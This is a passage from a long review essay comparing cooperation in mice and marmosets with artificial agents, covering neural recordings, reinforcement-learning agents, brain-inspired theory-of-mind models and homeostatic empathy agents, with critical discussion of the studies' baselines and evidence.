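The researchers recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in pain, reward and social decisions. They gave its neurons a protein that glows when a cell is active, and watched the glow through an implanted lens and a microscope small enough for a mouse to carry. They recorded 12,798 neurons in 17 pairs of mice, or about 376 per mouse.

Some neurons responded when a poke succeeded and others when it missed. A largely separate set responded when a mouse poked behind the opaque divider, although the movement was much the same. The activity also reflected the decision to wait or go ahead. A statistical classifier could use recordings made between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds before a poke to distinguish trials in which a mouse held back for an absent partner from trials in which both arrived and went ahead.

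Many neurons tracked either the mouse's own position or its partner's. The opaque divider cut the share tracking the mouse's own position by 23% and the share tracking the partner's by 76%. Mice with more partner-tracking neurons cooperated better, though these neurons accounted for only about 18% of the variation in performance between mice. The number of neurons tracking a mouse's own position was unrelated to performance.

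To test whether the region contributes to cooperation, Jiang and colleagues quietened its neurons for a whole session in 18 pairs of mice, using a drug that acts on an engineered receptor. The mice had fewer correct trials, timed their pokes less closely and waited less, but they moved around normally and were as keen as before to visit an unfamiliar mouse. In another group, silencing the neurons with one second of light just before the poke lowered the success rate, while the same light after the poke did not affect the trials that followed.

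This timing result is the best evidence that the region matters for the decision, because a drowsy or confused animal would have performed worse regardless of when the light was delivered. The result is less certain because the experimenters delivered the light by hand and knew which mice were in which group. Silencing also affected neurons in the region generally, so, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, it remains untested whether the partner-tracking neurons in particular are responsible for the effect.

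### The same problem on a grid

The artificial version used an 8-by-8 grid divided down the middle. Each agent had its own half, with a port tile near the top and a water tile near the bottom. Both tiles moved to random places after every success, so an agent couldn't rely on a memorised route and a fixed rhythm. To earn a reward, the two agents had to enter their port tiles within two time steps of each other and then go to their water tiles.

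Each agent was a recurrent neural network with 256 units. At every step it received the coordinates of both agents, both ports and its own water tile, and it chose to move up, down, left or right or to stay put. The two networks shared no weights and learned separately by reinforcement learning. The reward for an episode was

reward = 4 × (correct trials) − 0.5 × (misses) − 0.1 × (steps)

This formula rewards an agent for waiting until its partner is ready. Suppose an agent is beside its port while its partner is five steps from the partner's port. If the agent waits and pokes in time with its partner, it earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If it pokes at once, it loses another half point for the miss and still has to wait just as long, so it earns about 3. An agent can benefit from waiting only if it takes account of where its partner is.

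The agents learned to cooperate. When the partner was far from its port, they paused or even stepped back, which evened out the two agents' distances to their ports. Agents that did this more also earned more rewards when paired with agents from other pairs. When the researchers removed the partner's position from the input of trained agents, correct trials dropped sharply. Agents that never had this information learned to drink alone but never learned to cooperate.

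Jiang and colleagues identified "hold" units in the networks, which were active when an agent was near its port and its partner was far away. "Proceed" units were active when both agents were close. Both kinds were less common in agents trained to drink alone. The researchers then ablated these units, zeroing up to 40 per network. Without proceed units, the agents made 73% fewer pokes. Without hold units, they poked about as often as before but missed more, because they no longer held back. Removing the same number of other units had little effect, even when those units accounted for as much of the network's activity.

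This is finer causal evidence than exists for the mice, because the researchers could access every unit in the network. It shows only what these particular networks came to rely on.

The agents were also tested with unfamiliar partners, whereas the mice worked only with their cage mates. After their main training, the agents practised with a changing pool of partners. They could then cooperate with new ones, though these had learned the same task by the same method.

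### Activity that two brains share

The same laboratory had earlier compared activity in the brains of pairs of mice. For a 2025 paper in Nature, summarised in UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, Xingjian Zhang, Nguyen Phi and colleagues recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, another frontal region, while the mice interacted freely. They divided each mouse's activity into a "shared" part, which rises and falls with activity in the other mouse's brain, and a "unique" part, which does not.

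Methods of this kind generally take a weighted sum of all the neurons recorded in one mouse and another for its partner, choosing the weights so that the two sums vary together as closely as possible. This gives one shared dimension. The methods then set it aside and look for the next, stopping when the match is no better than it would be if the recordings were misaligned in time. If each mouse had only two recorded neurons, one that follows the distance between the animals and one that follows its own thirst, the method would give all the weight to the distance neurons, and thirst would end up in the part unique to each mouse.

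Two animals' brain activity can synchronise simply because they watch each other. *Correlated Neural Activity and Encoding of Behavior*, a 2019 study from the same laboratory, traced synchrony between mouse brains to neurons that encode the animal's own behaviour and its partner's. Suppose the behaviour of two mice, *a* and *b*, is unrelated and equally variable. If one brain's activity is *a* + *wb* and the other's is *b* + *wa*, where *w* is the weight each gives to its partner's behaviour, the correlation between the brains is 2*w*/(1 + *w*²). This is 0 when *w* = 0, 0.47 when *w* = 1/4 and 0.8 when *w* = 1/2, so the brains can look strongly synchronised even when each gives its partner's behaviour much less weight than its own.

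An even simpler explanation, mentioned in Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact*, is that two brains may match just because they are seeing or hearing the same thing. Zhang and Phi's team partly answers this. UCLA Health reports that the shared activity in mice came from each brain's representation of the two animals' distinct actions, and did not only reflect similar behavior.

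The team also trained artificial agents to interact, and shared activity emerged alongside their social behaviour. When the researchers disrupted the components that carried this activity, social behaviour fell substantially. UCLA Health overstates this result when it calls it "direct evidence that synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". If the shared activity consists largely of information about the partner, disrupting it leaves an agent with less of that information, which will make it less social whether or not synchrony itself has any effect. Jiang and colleagues got a similar drop in cooperation just by deleting the partner's coordinates.

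In the mouse recordings, the shared part was significantly larger in GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other cells, than in glutamatergic neurons, which excite them. An ordinary artificial network lacks these separate cell types. *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* reports a related difference in a computer model of three areas of the macaque brain. Silencing excitatory units in the two frontal areas did not affect how well the model's activity distinguished its own actions from another's, but silencing inhibitory units did. Cell types may therefore be worth copying. But Jiang and colleagues' agents cooperated without them, using units that could each excite some neighbours and inhibit others.

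### Marmosets at the levers

Work on marmosets, small monkeys that cooperate readily, suggests how an animal decides when to act. Two marmosets in adjacent transparent enclosures each have a lever, and both get a treat if they pull together. Meisner et al. built this apparatus, described in *Development of a Marmoset Apparatus for Automated Pulling to study cooperative behaviors*, because older, non-automated tests yielded too few attempts. The monkeys coordinate by watching each other. In *Diverse and Flexible Strategies Enable Successful Cooperation in Marmoset Dyads*, coordination suffered when the researchers blocked the monkeys' view of each other or replaced the partner with an automated one. The monkeys also changed their strategy depending on their partner.

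*Canonical decision computations underlie behavioral and neural signatures of cooperation in primates* uses a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of simple decisions, to describe when a monkey pulls. A quantity starts at some level, grows as evidence comes in, and triggers the pull when it reaches a threshold. It grows only while the monkey is looking at its partner. In an example with invented numbers, if the quantity starts at 2 and the threshold is 10, it might grow by 2 per second when the partner is clearly getting ready, so the monkey pulls after four seconds, but by only 1 per second when the partner hesitates, so the monkey takes eight. Neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex fit the model. Their firing rose faster when the evidence was stronger, and their baseline, which depended on the outcomes of earlier attempts, matched the starting level.

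Nobody has yet silenced the region during this task. In The Transmitter's *Cooperating marmosets extend decision-making model of the brain*, the neurobiologist Peggy Mason points out that the activity only correlates with the decision. It could drive the pull or reflect a decision made elsewhere.

### Why the agents resemble the mice

Jiang and colleagues' agents were ordinary networks trained with a standard method. The designers supplied neither a rule about waiting nor a module for tracking partners, and the agents acquired both through training. Weizhe Hong, the senior author, says in UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that this suggests "fundamental computational principles underlying cooperation", and the paper extends the point to any intelligent system that cooperates in real time. These are broad conclusions to draw from one species, one task and one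 kind of network.

A more modest explanation is that there are few ways to succeed at the task. To get the reward, a learner has to know where its partner is, wait when the partner is far away and go when the partner is near. Mice and networks that succeed will each contain something that does this, which follows from Gershman's argument about the structure of problems.

The differences between mice and agents also support this explanation, because their behaviour matched only where the two tasks made the same demand. The agents showed no equivalent of the mice's approaches to the divider or nose-to-nose contact. The researchers hadn't expected any, because each agent received its partner's exact position at every step, whereas a mouse has to go and look.

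If so, the resemblance suggests that engineers don't need to copy a brain, at least for tasks like this one. An engineer who wants an agent that waits for its partner can use ordinary training on a task where waiting leads to reward.

Experiments on a video game support the same point more strongly because they include proper baselines. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make soup in a shared kitchen with partners who were quick at some jobs and slow at others. The agents were standard recurrent networks, rewarded only for soup, but they came to represent how fast each partner was at each job. They also did well with partners they had not met in training. Networks without memory did worse, as did networks trained with a single partner. The representation was much weaker in agents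 that couldn't tell the partner which job to do. The agents therefore needed memory, a variety of partners and some use for the knowledge, but only memory is part of the architecture, and engineers already know how to build it.

Similar convergence has turned up in tasks done alone. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (2022) found marked similarities between a mouse's parietal cortex and a reinforcement-learning agent optimised for the same task. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 language and vision models with scans of people looking at pictures. The better a model performed, the more its activity resembled the brain's, though none had been trained to imitate a brain. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found something like the synchrony between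 mice in language models, and it correlated strongly with how well the models performed socially.

Training doesn't always lead agents to the same solution, however. In *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices*, agents learned a gambling game with an inflating balloon and split into two types, largely because of their random starting weights and differences in the task settings. People fell into similar groups, and the pattern of activity behind their successful play matched that of the better type of agent. A task may therefore limit which solutions work well without guaranteeing that a learner finds one.

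Brains may also need less practice to reach a good solution. The cooperative stage gave the mice 30 half-hour sessions, or 54,000 seconds of practice. The agents had 4,000 rounds of 4,000 steps, a total of 16 million, or about 300 for every second of the mice's practice. The comparison is rough, because the mice started with evolved brains and weeks of living with other mice, while the agents had practised only drinking alone. Still, two learners can reach the same solution after very different amounts of practice, and a feature copied from the brain might be worth having if it reduced the amount an agent needs. Researchers have since derived a network design from these findings.

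### What similarity measures miss

The case for convergence is only as strong as the measures of similarity behind it. Any system that solves the poking task must carry information about the partner's position, because the right action depends on it. Finding that information in both a mouse and a network shows that they face the same problem, but gives little evidence about whether they solve it in the same way.

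Marmosets appear to build up evidence over several seconds of looking. The artificial agents knew their partner's exact position at every step, so they had much less evidence to gather. An agent could have hold and proceed units, and match the mice on every measure in the study, without using a process like the marmosets'.

A network can also contain information that is of little use to it. In the soup-making experiments, even the agents that couldn't direct their partners encoded some information about how fast those partners were. Ablation is therefore important because it tests whether a network relies on the information it contains. Unfortunately, in mice the researchers could silence the region as a whole but not the partner-tracking neurons alone.

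Overall similarity scores depend on how they are calculated. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, gave language models the same texts and measured how similarly the models arranged those texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model phi-4 scored 0.92 against itself when scores were averaged over every pairing of layers, but 1 when each layer was matched with its closest counterpart. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.106 with averaging and 0.288 with matching. The choice of texts also mattered, as scores based on maths problems agreed less well with scores based on encyclopedia articles. We should therefore expect a measure of how brain-like a network is to depend on what the network was shown and how the scores were combined.

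Jiang and colleagues avoided reducing the comparison to one number, but their approach tends to make the mice and the networks look more alike than they are. They designed the artificial task to mirror the mouse task and looked in the networks for the categories they had studied in the mice. This is a sensible way to test whether a particular feature reappears, but it is much less likely to reveal features that the networks have and the mice lack.

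### A stag hunt without hares

The tasks were also very simple. A mouse that pokes alone gets nothing, so it has no solo reward, like the hare in the stag hunt, to tempt it away from its partner. For the artificial agents, a poke gains 4 if the partner joins in and loses 0.5 if not. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, poking beats never poking when 4*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the partner joins in. That threshold is about 11%, compared with 75% in the stag hunt. The difficulty is therefore almost entirely in the timing, and the tasks require little trust.

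The mice and the agents also had no say in what they were working for, so they cooperated but did not collaborate. The two partners had identical jobs. If convergence comes from the demands of the task, we can't infer from a task that demands so little what agents would develop if they had to negotiate, divide up different jobs or decide whether a partner was honest.

Some animal experiments are beginning to use more demanding tasks. *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior* introduces a foraging task for pairs of mice, designed to study how leaders and followers coordinate. A version for artificial agents would be a harder test of convergence, because the roles can be divided in more than one way and two networks might settle on a division that no pair of mice would use.

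## Simulated agents built to model their partners

Jiang and colleagues trained artificial agents that learned to track their partners without a component designed for it. Other researchers build in such a component, based on a theory of how brains or people make sense of others, and measure whether the agent then works better with a partner. They can also rerun the experiment with the component removed or replaced by an ordinary one, but few of the studies run both comparisons.

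### Spiking agents that guess the next move

Much of the early work came from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) connected spiking modules named after brain areas. They wanted an agent in a grid world to recognise that another agent held a false belief about its surroundings, and to help it out of danger.

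In 2023 the journal *Patterns* published a successor, whose code is public under the name *MAToM*. It has two predictors of what another agent will do. One uses the agent's own experience, in effect predicting that the other will do what the agent itself would do in its position. Psychologists call this way of understanding people simulation theory, and Cuzzolin (2026) points out in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that it assumes other minds work much like one's own. The other predictor uses what the agent has seen others do. The agent adjusts its action to both predictions, and in simulated games of cooperation and competition it earned more reward than ordinary multi-agent learners.

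The usual building block of such networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −V + I

Here V is the unit's voltage, I is the input it receives, and τ sets how slowly it responds. Input raises V while leakage lowers it. When V passes a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and V drops back to its resting value. Suppose the threshold is 1 and V starts at 0. A steady input of 2 produces a pulse after 0.69τ and an input of 1.1 after 2.4τ, but an input of 0.9 never produces one, because the leak cancels the input before V reaches 1. The unit therefore pulses often when input is strong and not at all when it is weak. The equation doesn't represent other agents, so any ability to collaborate has to come from how the designer connects and trains the units.

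Li, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of personality improved Spiking actor network for efficient multi-agent cooperation*, built an agent that predicts its partner's next action in the soup-making game Overcooked. Before each move, a "personality estimator" turns a record of the partner's last five steps into 12 weights that add up to 1. Each weight applies to a small network that represents one personality and gives a probability for each of the six possible actions. The agent's forecast is the weighted average of these probabilities. For example, if there were only two personalities, one with a weight of 0.7 that fetches an onion 80% of the time and one with a weight of 0.3 that does so 10% of the time, the forecast chance of fetching an onion would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%.

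The forecast then goes into the agent's own choice:

a ~ ρ(a | o, â)

The agent samples its action *a* from the probabilities that its spiking network ρ assigns, given its observation *o* and its prediction *â* of its partner's action. An ordinary agent would use only *o*.

Li and colleagues added a reward for diversity because twelve personalities are of little use if they all behave alike. The reward is the logarithm of a determinant, which measures how spread out a set of arrows is. For two personalities drawn as arrows of length one, the determinant is the squared sine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when they coincide.

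They trained five agents by each of three methods, then paired every agent with the partners from its method's other four training runs. A delivered soup earned 20 points. The average scores were:

| Agent | Partner from its own training | Partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 191.0 | 41.8 |
| Spiking network | 127.8 | 112.2 |
| Spiking network with partner model | 149.2 | 152.0 |

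The ordinary network did best with the familiar partner, making between nine and ten soups, but made about two with an unfamiliar one. The test with unfamiliar partners is meant to detect this failure. The spiking agent with the partner model did equally well with both.

At face value, switching to spiking units accounts for 70 of the 110 points gained with strangers, and the partner model for the other 40. Li and colleagues suggest that spiking units resist noise better, and that an unfamiliar partner is a kind of noise. They also checked whether the ordinary network had trained for too long. Its scores with strangers improved with more training, so they conclude that overfitting was not the main cause of its lower scores. But an agent can get used to one partner's habits at any stage of training, so the check does not rule out overfitting to a partner.

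The methods also differed in their training partners. The ordinary agent trained with another ordinary agent, the plain spiking agent with an ordinary partner unlike itself, and the full agent with the 12 personalities as its partner. The strangers differed accordingly, and the full agent's "strangers" were apparently another set of personalities built to the same plan. Li and colleagues also did not include an ordinary network with the same partner model, which would have been the most informative comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 152.0 depends on spikes.

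Removing the record of the partner's steps cut the agent's score with its own training partner from 149 to 2.4, and using six personalities instead of 12 cut it to 0.5. The plain spiking agent, which never had a partner model, scored 127.8, so an impaired partner model was far worse than none. This is probably because the personalities also play the partner during training, so impairing them impairs the partner too. Removing the diversity reward is a less disruptive test. It lowered the score with strangers from 152.0 to 131.4, which is decent evidence that variety among the personalities helped.

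### One model for the whole team

Predicting each partner separately takes more computation as a team grows. If each of ten agents keeps a separate model of each of the other nine, the team needs 90 models. In *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced these separate models with a single shared one. They took the idea from a psychological theory that people can represent a group they belong to as having one perspective with many members.

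The model first compresses the observations of all the agents into a list of numbers, which Zhao and colleagues call the collective mental state. A recurrent network then works out how this state will change, given what the agents do. Finally, a decoder turns the new state into predictions of what each agent will observe, do and earn. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called free energy:

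F = −E[ln p(o | s)] + D[q(s) ‖ p(s)]

The observations are *o* and the hidden state behind them is *s*. The first term is the average surprise, which is large when the model assigned low probability to what the agents then observed. In the second term, D measures how far the model's current belief about the state, *q*, has moved from its earlier expectation, *p*. A good model predicts observations well without constantly needing large revisions to *q*.

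Each agent uses the model's predicted next observation as an extra input to its decisions, much as Li and colleagues' cook used its partner's predicted action. The agents also use the model as an imagined world to practise in, so they learn more from each real move.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the game StarCraft and on tasks in which two to four agents had to cover the same number of targets, each heading for a different one. It learned faster than four standard multi-agent methods, VDN, QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO, and performed better by the end. After 300,000 training steps it also beat MAToM. In the target task, where scores are negative and higher is better, a pair of agents averaged −86 against MAToM's −118, and a team of four averaged −220 against −299. A pair that differed in size and speed scored 57 against MAToM's 5.

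These are stronger baselines than Li and colleagues used, but comparing against them doesn't isolate the effect of modelling a partner. The four standard methods learn only from real moves, whereas the new agents also practise on imagined ones. Engineers already use imagined practice for agents that work alone, and Zhao and colleagues took part of their predictor from that work. The new agents' advantage may come from the extra practice rather than the partner model, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test agents that had only one of the two. For the StarCraft tasks, they also trained the collective model for 200,000 steps beforehand, a head start that the standard methods didn't have.

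Zhao and colleagues did, however, replace the spiking decision network with an ordinary one in StarCraft. That version also beat the standard methods, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from the spikes. It is more doubtful that the system has a theory of mind. Every agent in the target task can see everything, so there are no hidden beliefs to infer, and the model learns to predict positions and speeds, which doesn't require modelling a mind. The agents in each team also trained together, so the study doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar partner.

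### Planning around what a partner believes

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to reach preferred observations and to reduce its uncertainty. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, added beliefs about a partner's beliefs to it. Their agents don't learn by trial and error. They plan, choosing the action with the lowest expected free energy:

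G(a) = E[−ln P(o | C) − D(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))] + expected G of later actions

*C* represents the agent's preferences as probabilities, so an observation the agent prefers is treated as likely and adds little to G. The second term is information gain, the distance D between the agent's beliefs after the observation, Q(s | o), and its beliefs before, Q(s). It has a minus sign because learning something makes an action more attractive. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(−G).

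Suppose an agent gives finding an apple a preference of 0.9 and finding nothing 0.1, and looks one step ahead. One tile certainly has an apple. Going there carries a penalty of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the agent learns nothing, so G is 0.11. Another tile has an apple with a probability of one half. The average penalty there is 1.20, but the visit reveals whether the apple is there, which lowers G by ln 2, or 0.69, to 0.51. The agent goes to the known apple 60% of the time. Now suppose the agent keeps the same preferences but works out that its partner will eat the known apple first. G for that tile rises to 2.30, and the agent explores the other tile 86% of the time.

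To make such a forecast, the agent keeps four sets of beliefs, covering itself, the world, the partner's situation and what the partner believes about the world. The fourth set lets the agent represent a partner's mistaken beliefs. For example, an agent that has just eaten an apple can represent that its partner still thinks the apple is there.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a grid of three by three tiles. Two agents, red and purple, stand equally far from an apple that both know about, and other tiles may or may not have one. Only red has theory of mind. Its planning for one step runs as follows:

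1. Red takes what it thinks purple believes and wants, works out what purple will probably do, and predicts how purple's beliefs would change as a result. It expects purple to head for the known apple.
2. Red updates its own picture of the world to allow for purple's move. It then weighs each of its own possible actions against each likely action of purple's.
3. For every such pair of actions, red works out what it would itself observe and what it would then believe.
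4. Red does the same for purple, combining where it thinks purple will be with its own picture of the world.
5. Red passes the values of all these branches back to the present, weights them by how likely they are, and chooses.

To look further ahead, red repeats the procedure from the end of each branch. In the test, red chose with a probability of 0.95 to go left towards an unexplored tile, and both agents got an apple. When red lacked theory of mind, both went for the known apple and only one got it. In a second task, the agents started at opposite corners and had to change places. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route, through the middle, and got stuck there permanently. When red had theory of mind, it went round the middle instead.

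The baseline used the same planner without a partner model, so the comparison isolates that model's effect better than any comparison in the spiking studies. But the baseline is weak. When the agents had to change places, it treated each valid move by the partner as equally likely, even though both agents had an obvious route. A few lines of code predicting that the partner would take the shortest path would probably have avoided the collision without theory of mind or neuroscience.

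The two tasks also did not use the agents' most interesting feature, the ability to allow for a partner's false beliefs. Both agents could see each other's positions, and in the apple task they began with identical knowledge, so red did not need this ability when it made its first choice. A better test would move the apple while purple was looking the other way.

Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They show single illustrative runs rather than averages over many, they give the red agent the purple agent's preferences, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the apple task, each agent has six possible actions, so two agents have 36 joint actions per step and 46,656 possible sequences over three steps. Three agents have about ten million. The planner reduces the computation by discarding unlikely branches, but planning three steps on nine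 tiles is still far simpler than planning in a kitchen.

It is also unclear what would happen if both agents had theory of mind of this kind. Each would expect the other to go for the known apple, so both might politely leave it alone. (Neither would be polite in any real sense. Red predicts purple but gives no weight to whether purple eats, unlike agents in later work that adds a term for empathy.)

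### From mouse signals to attention heads

Of the studies here, *Learning to work with others*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, goes most directly from a specific brain finding to a machine. The spiking networks and the planner start from general theories about neurons and minds, while the dissertation starts from recordings of the nose-poking mice. Its early chapters describe how the mouse brain processes information about the animal itself and about its partner separately, and represents the partner's position relative to the animal's own. The last study builds both features into an artificial agent and tests it in unfamiliar social settings.

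The agent uses attention, the mechanism mentioned earlier for transformers. An attention "head" scores the items in view, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average. Suppose a partner stands three tiles to the right and the water is five tiles to the left. A single head that weights them equally passes on an average position one tile to the left, where there is nothing. Two heads can pass on both positions. Real networks describe each item with many numbers, so a single head loses less information than in this example, but it still has to divide its weight between the items.

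An egocentric view, which gives the position of everything relative to the agent, should help the agent in new surroundings. If the agent is in column 2 and its partner is in column 5, the partner is three columns to the right. The same is true if they are in columns 4 and 7, so what the agent learned in one place applies in the other.

After training, one head concentrated on the partner and the other on the environment, though nobody had assigned them these roles. The two-head agents did significantly better in new social scenarios and environments than both one-head agents and convolutional networks. The result is promising, and the one-head agent is the right kind of baseline because it is also an attention network.

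The agents had separate heads for the partner and the surroundings, whereas the mice had separate signals for themselves and their partners. This may be because an agent with an egocentric view is always at the centre of it and has little need to locate itself. If so, the two-channel design came from the mouse, but the task determined what each channel represented.

Outside readers can't yet check how large the benefit was, because the university has embargoed the dissertation until September 2, 2027, and the public abstract gives no scores. The full text should show whether the one-head and convolutional agents had the same egocentric view as the two-head agents, and a similar number of weights. If they saw the grid from above, the change of viewpoint might explain most of the improvement. I would most like to see results for agents with four or eight heads. If these generalise as well as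 agents with two, the lesson from the mouse is only that one head is too few, which engineers already suspected.

Engineers had been giving cooperating agents several attention heads for years. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used four and measured how evenly each head spread its attention using entropy, which is 0 when a head attends to a single agent and highest when it attends to all agents equally. Different agents came to rely on different combinations of heads, but the heads' roles overlapped, and the study concluded that a separate head for each agent was unnecessary. *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added an attention module to a convolutional network for the purely practical reason that agents may never form complex joint strategies if they ignore what the others have worked out.

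Attention schema theory, in neuroscience, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that people can use the same model to work out what others are attending to. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tried several ways of building such a model into cooperating agents. The best design used a recurrent component inside the agent to control its attention. They call the results preliminary, and because they compared ways of connecting the parts, the study is better evidence about how to build an attention schema than about whether to include one.

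Engineers can also give agents information about their partners directly, so the agents don't have to infer it. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), each agent receives a map of where its partner was attending one step earlier. Training rewards the pair for attending to the same object, but only if the object matters to the task. Each agent also sees a differently rearranged version of the scene, which stops the pair from relying on private conventions. People can't send an attention map, so a machine that works with them would still have to infer where they are looking.

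### Does a partner model have to be brain-like?

A model of a partner clearly can help an agent. Pitliya and colleagues' planner did better with one, and so did Li and colleagues' cooking agent, allowing for the differences in training. But neither study gave the same partner model to an otherwise ordinary agent, and other research suggests that such an agent might do well.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a standard network to infer what a partner in the game Overcooked intends to do. The designers list intentions a cook could have, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and the network estimates the probability of each from its observations. It is trained on correct labels supplied by the game, with a large penalty for confident mistakes. The method borrows the idea of theory of mind from psychology but takes nothing from how neurons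 work. An intention missing from the designers' list would be hard to identify.

An agent can model its partner without a neural network. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that uses the rules of probability to infer what kind of agent it is playing with, and cooperates if it infers that the other is like itself. Cooperation emerged in simulations of evolution. The agent has to decide whether to cooperate with a given partner at all, a question that the spiking and active-inference studies mostly leave aside. In Overcooked the cooks share every reward, so a cook has no reason to doubt a partner's motives.

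The work of Mon-Williams and colleagues most challenges the case for adding a special component to model partners, because their plain recurrent agents learned to represent how good each partner was at each job. When the researchers replaced a partner mid-game with a cook who had the opposite strengths, the agents adapted quickly without a personality estimator. A recurrent agent trained with varied partners is therefore the baseline that a brain-inspired partner model has to beat. Li and colleagues discuss earlier methods that train agents with a pool of partners, but their own ordinary baseline trained with one partner and received no record of that partner's past actions.

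A built-in partner model could still be worth having if it reduced the training an agent needs or helped designers predict how the agent would behave with an unfamiliar partner. Pitliya and colleagues' planner needs no training once someone has described the task to it. This is a real advantage, but it comes from planning with a ready-made model, whether or not that model came from neuroscience.

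Designers may also be borrowing from unsettled theories. Cuzzolin reviews the neuroscience of theory of mind and concludes that it cannot yet strongly inform the design of a machine version. Researchers still debate whether any brain structures are specialised for theory of mind. Mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same, were once a popular candidate. Brain stimulation studies now suggest that the areas containing them help people distinguish types of grip, but not infer the intention behind a grip. Gorgan Mohammadi and Ganjtabesh (2024), in *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning*, built a spiking agent based on the mirror neuron system. It watches an expert, infers the expert's goals and copies what the expert does. Even if such an agent works well, that wouldn't show that people understand each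 other in the same way.

The University of Tehran study is the closest to an independent follow-up of the spiking work, but it tests a different model on a different problem. No outside group appears to have published a replication of MAToM, the collective-mind model, the active-inference planner or the two-head network, though MAToM's code is available to anyone who wants to try. Researchers from the laboratory that built both MAToM and the collective-mind model made the comparison between them. Comparisons with strong standard methods are also scarce for work with unfamiliar partners, where they matter most. The collective-mind model was compared with reasonably strong methods in teams that had trained together, but none of the four designs seems to have been tested with strangers against the best standard methods for that purpose.

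None of the studies included human participants, although Overcooked is a common test of how well machines work with people. Li and colleagues added adjustable random noise to the personality estimate to allow for partners who behave irrationally. But the agent learned how much noise to expect from simulated cooks, and nobody has checked whether people are irrational in the same way.

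## Agents given bodily needs and empathy

A model of a partner helps an agent predict what the partner will do, but gives it no reason to prefer that the partner does well. Some researchers look for that reason in bodily needs. Animals have to keep internal states such as temperature and energy within a range they can survive, a process called homeostasis. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued that feelings arise from this process. Social animals also pick up each other's feelings. If one animal's distress upsets another, the second has a reason to help, because helping can relieve its own distress. The primatologist Frans de Waal has proposed this as a basis for altruism.

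*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) explores the idea with simulated agents. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) adds agents that have to read a partner's condition from outward signs. Yoshida and Man describe the agents as "vulnerable" because an agent in poor condition is less able to look after itself. Words such as "hungry" and "care" are shorthand here. A hungry agent has a low energy variable, and an agent cares about its partner if the partner's energy affects its own reward.

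### A reward for staying near a set value

A homeostatic agent earns its reward by keeping internal variables close to a set value. Yoshida and Man use the formula

reward = β × (D before − D after)

where D, the "drive", measures how far the agent is from the set value, and β is a fixed scale. Moving closer to the set value earns a reward, and drifting away costs one.

In one environment, the set value for energy is 0, D is the square of the energy level, β is 100 and a meal adds 0.1. Ignoring the small amount of energy an agent burns at each step, an agent at −0.5 that eats moves to −0.4, so D falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the reward is 9. An agent at −0.1 gets a reward of 1 from the same meal. An agent already at 0 gets −1 because it has overeaten.

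To couple two agents, Yoshida and Man add part of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

They set w at 0.5. An agent that feeds a partner at −0.5 therefore earns 4.5.

### A partner that cannot reach the food

The simplest environment imitates an experiment by de Waal, in which a mesh separated two capuchin monkeys and the only one with food shared it. In the simulation, the agent with the food, called the possessor, either eats or passes food to its partner at each step, and the partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. When an agent with high energy doesn't eat, its energy has a 10% chance per step of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

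Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first could not observe its partner's energy, and its drive was not coupled to its partner's. The second could observe its partner's energy but had no coupling, which they call cognitive empathy. The third had the coupling but could not observe its partner's energy, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both the coupling and the ability to observe its partner's energy.

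Across 20 runs of each condition, only the coupled possessors kept both agents going for long. Possessors that only observed a hungry partner did no better than those with no information about their partner. Coupled possessors that couldn't observe their partner passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those with both kinds of empathy were better at passing food when the partner needed it.

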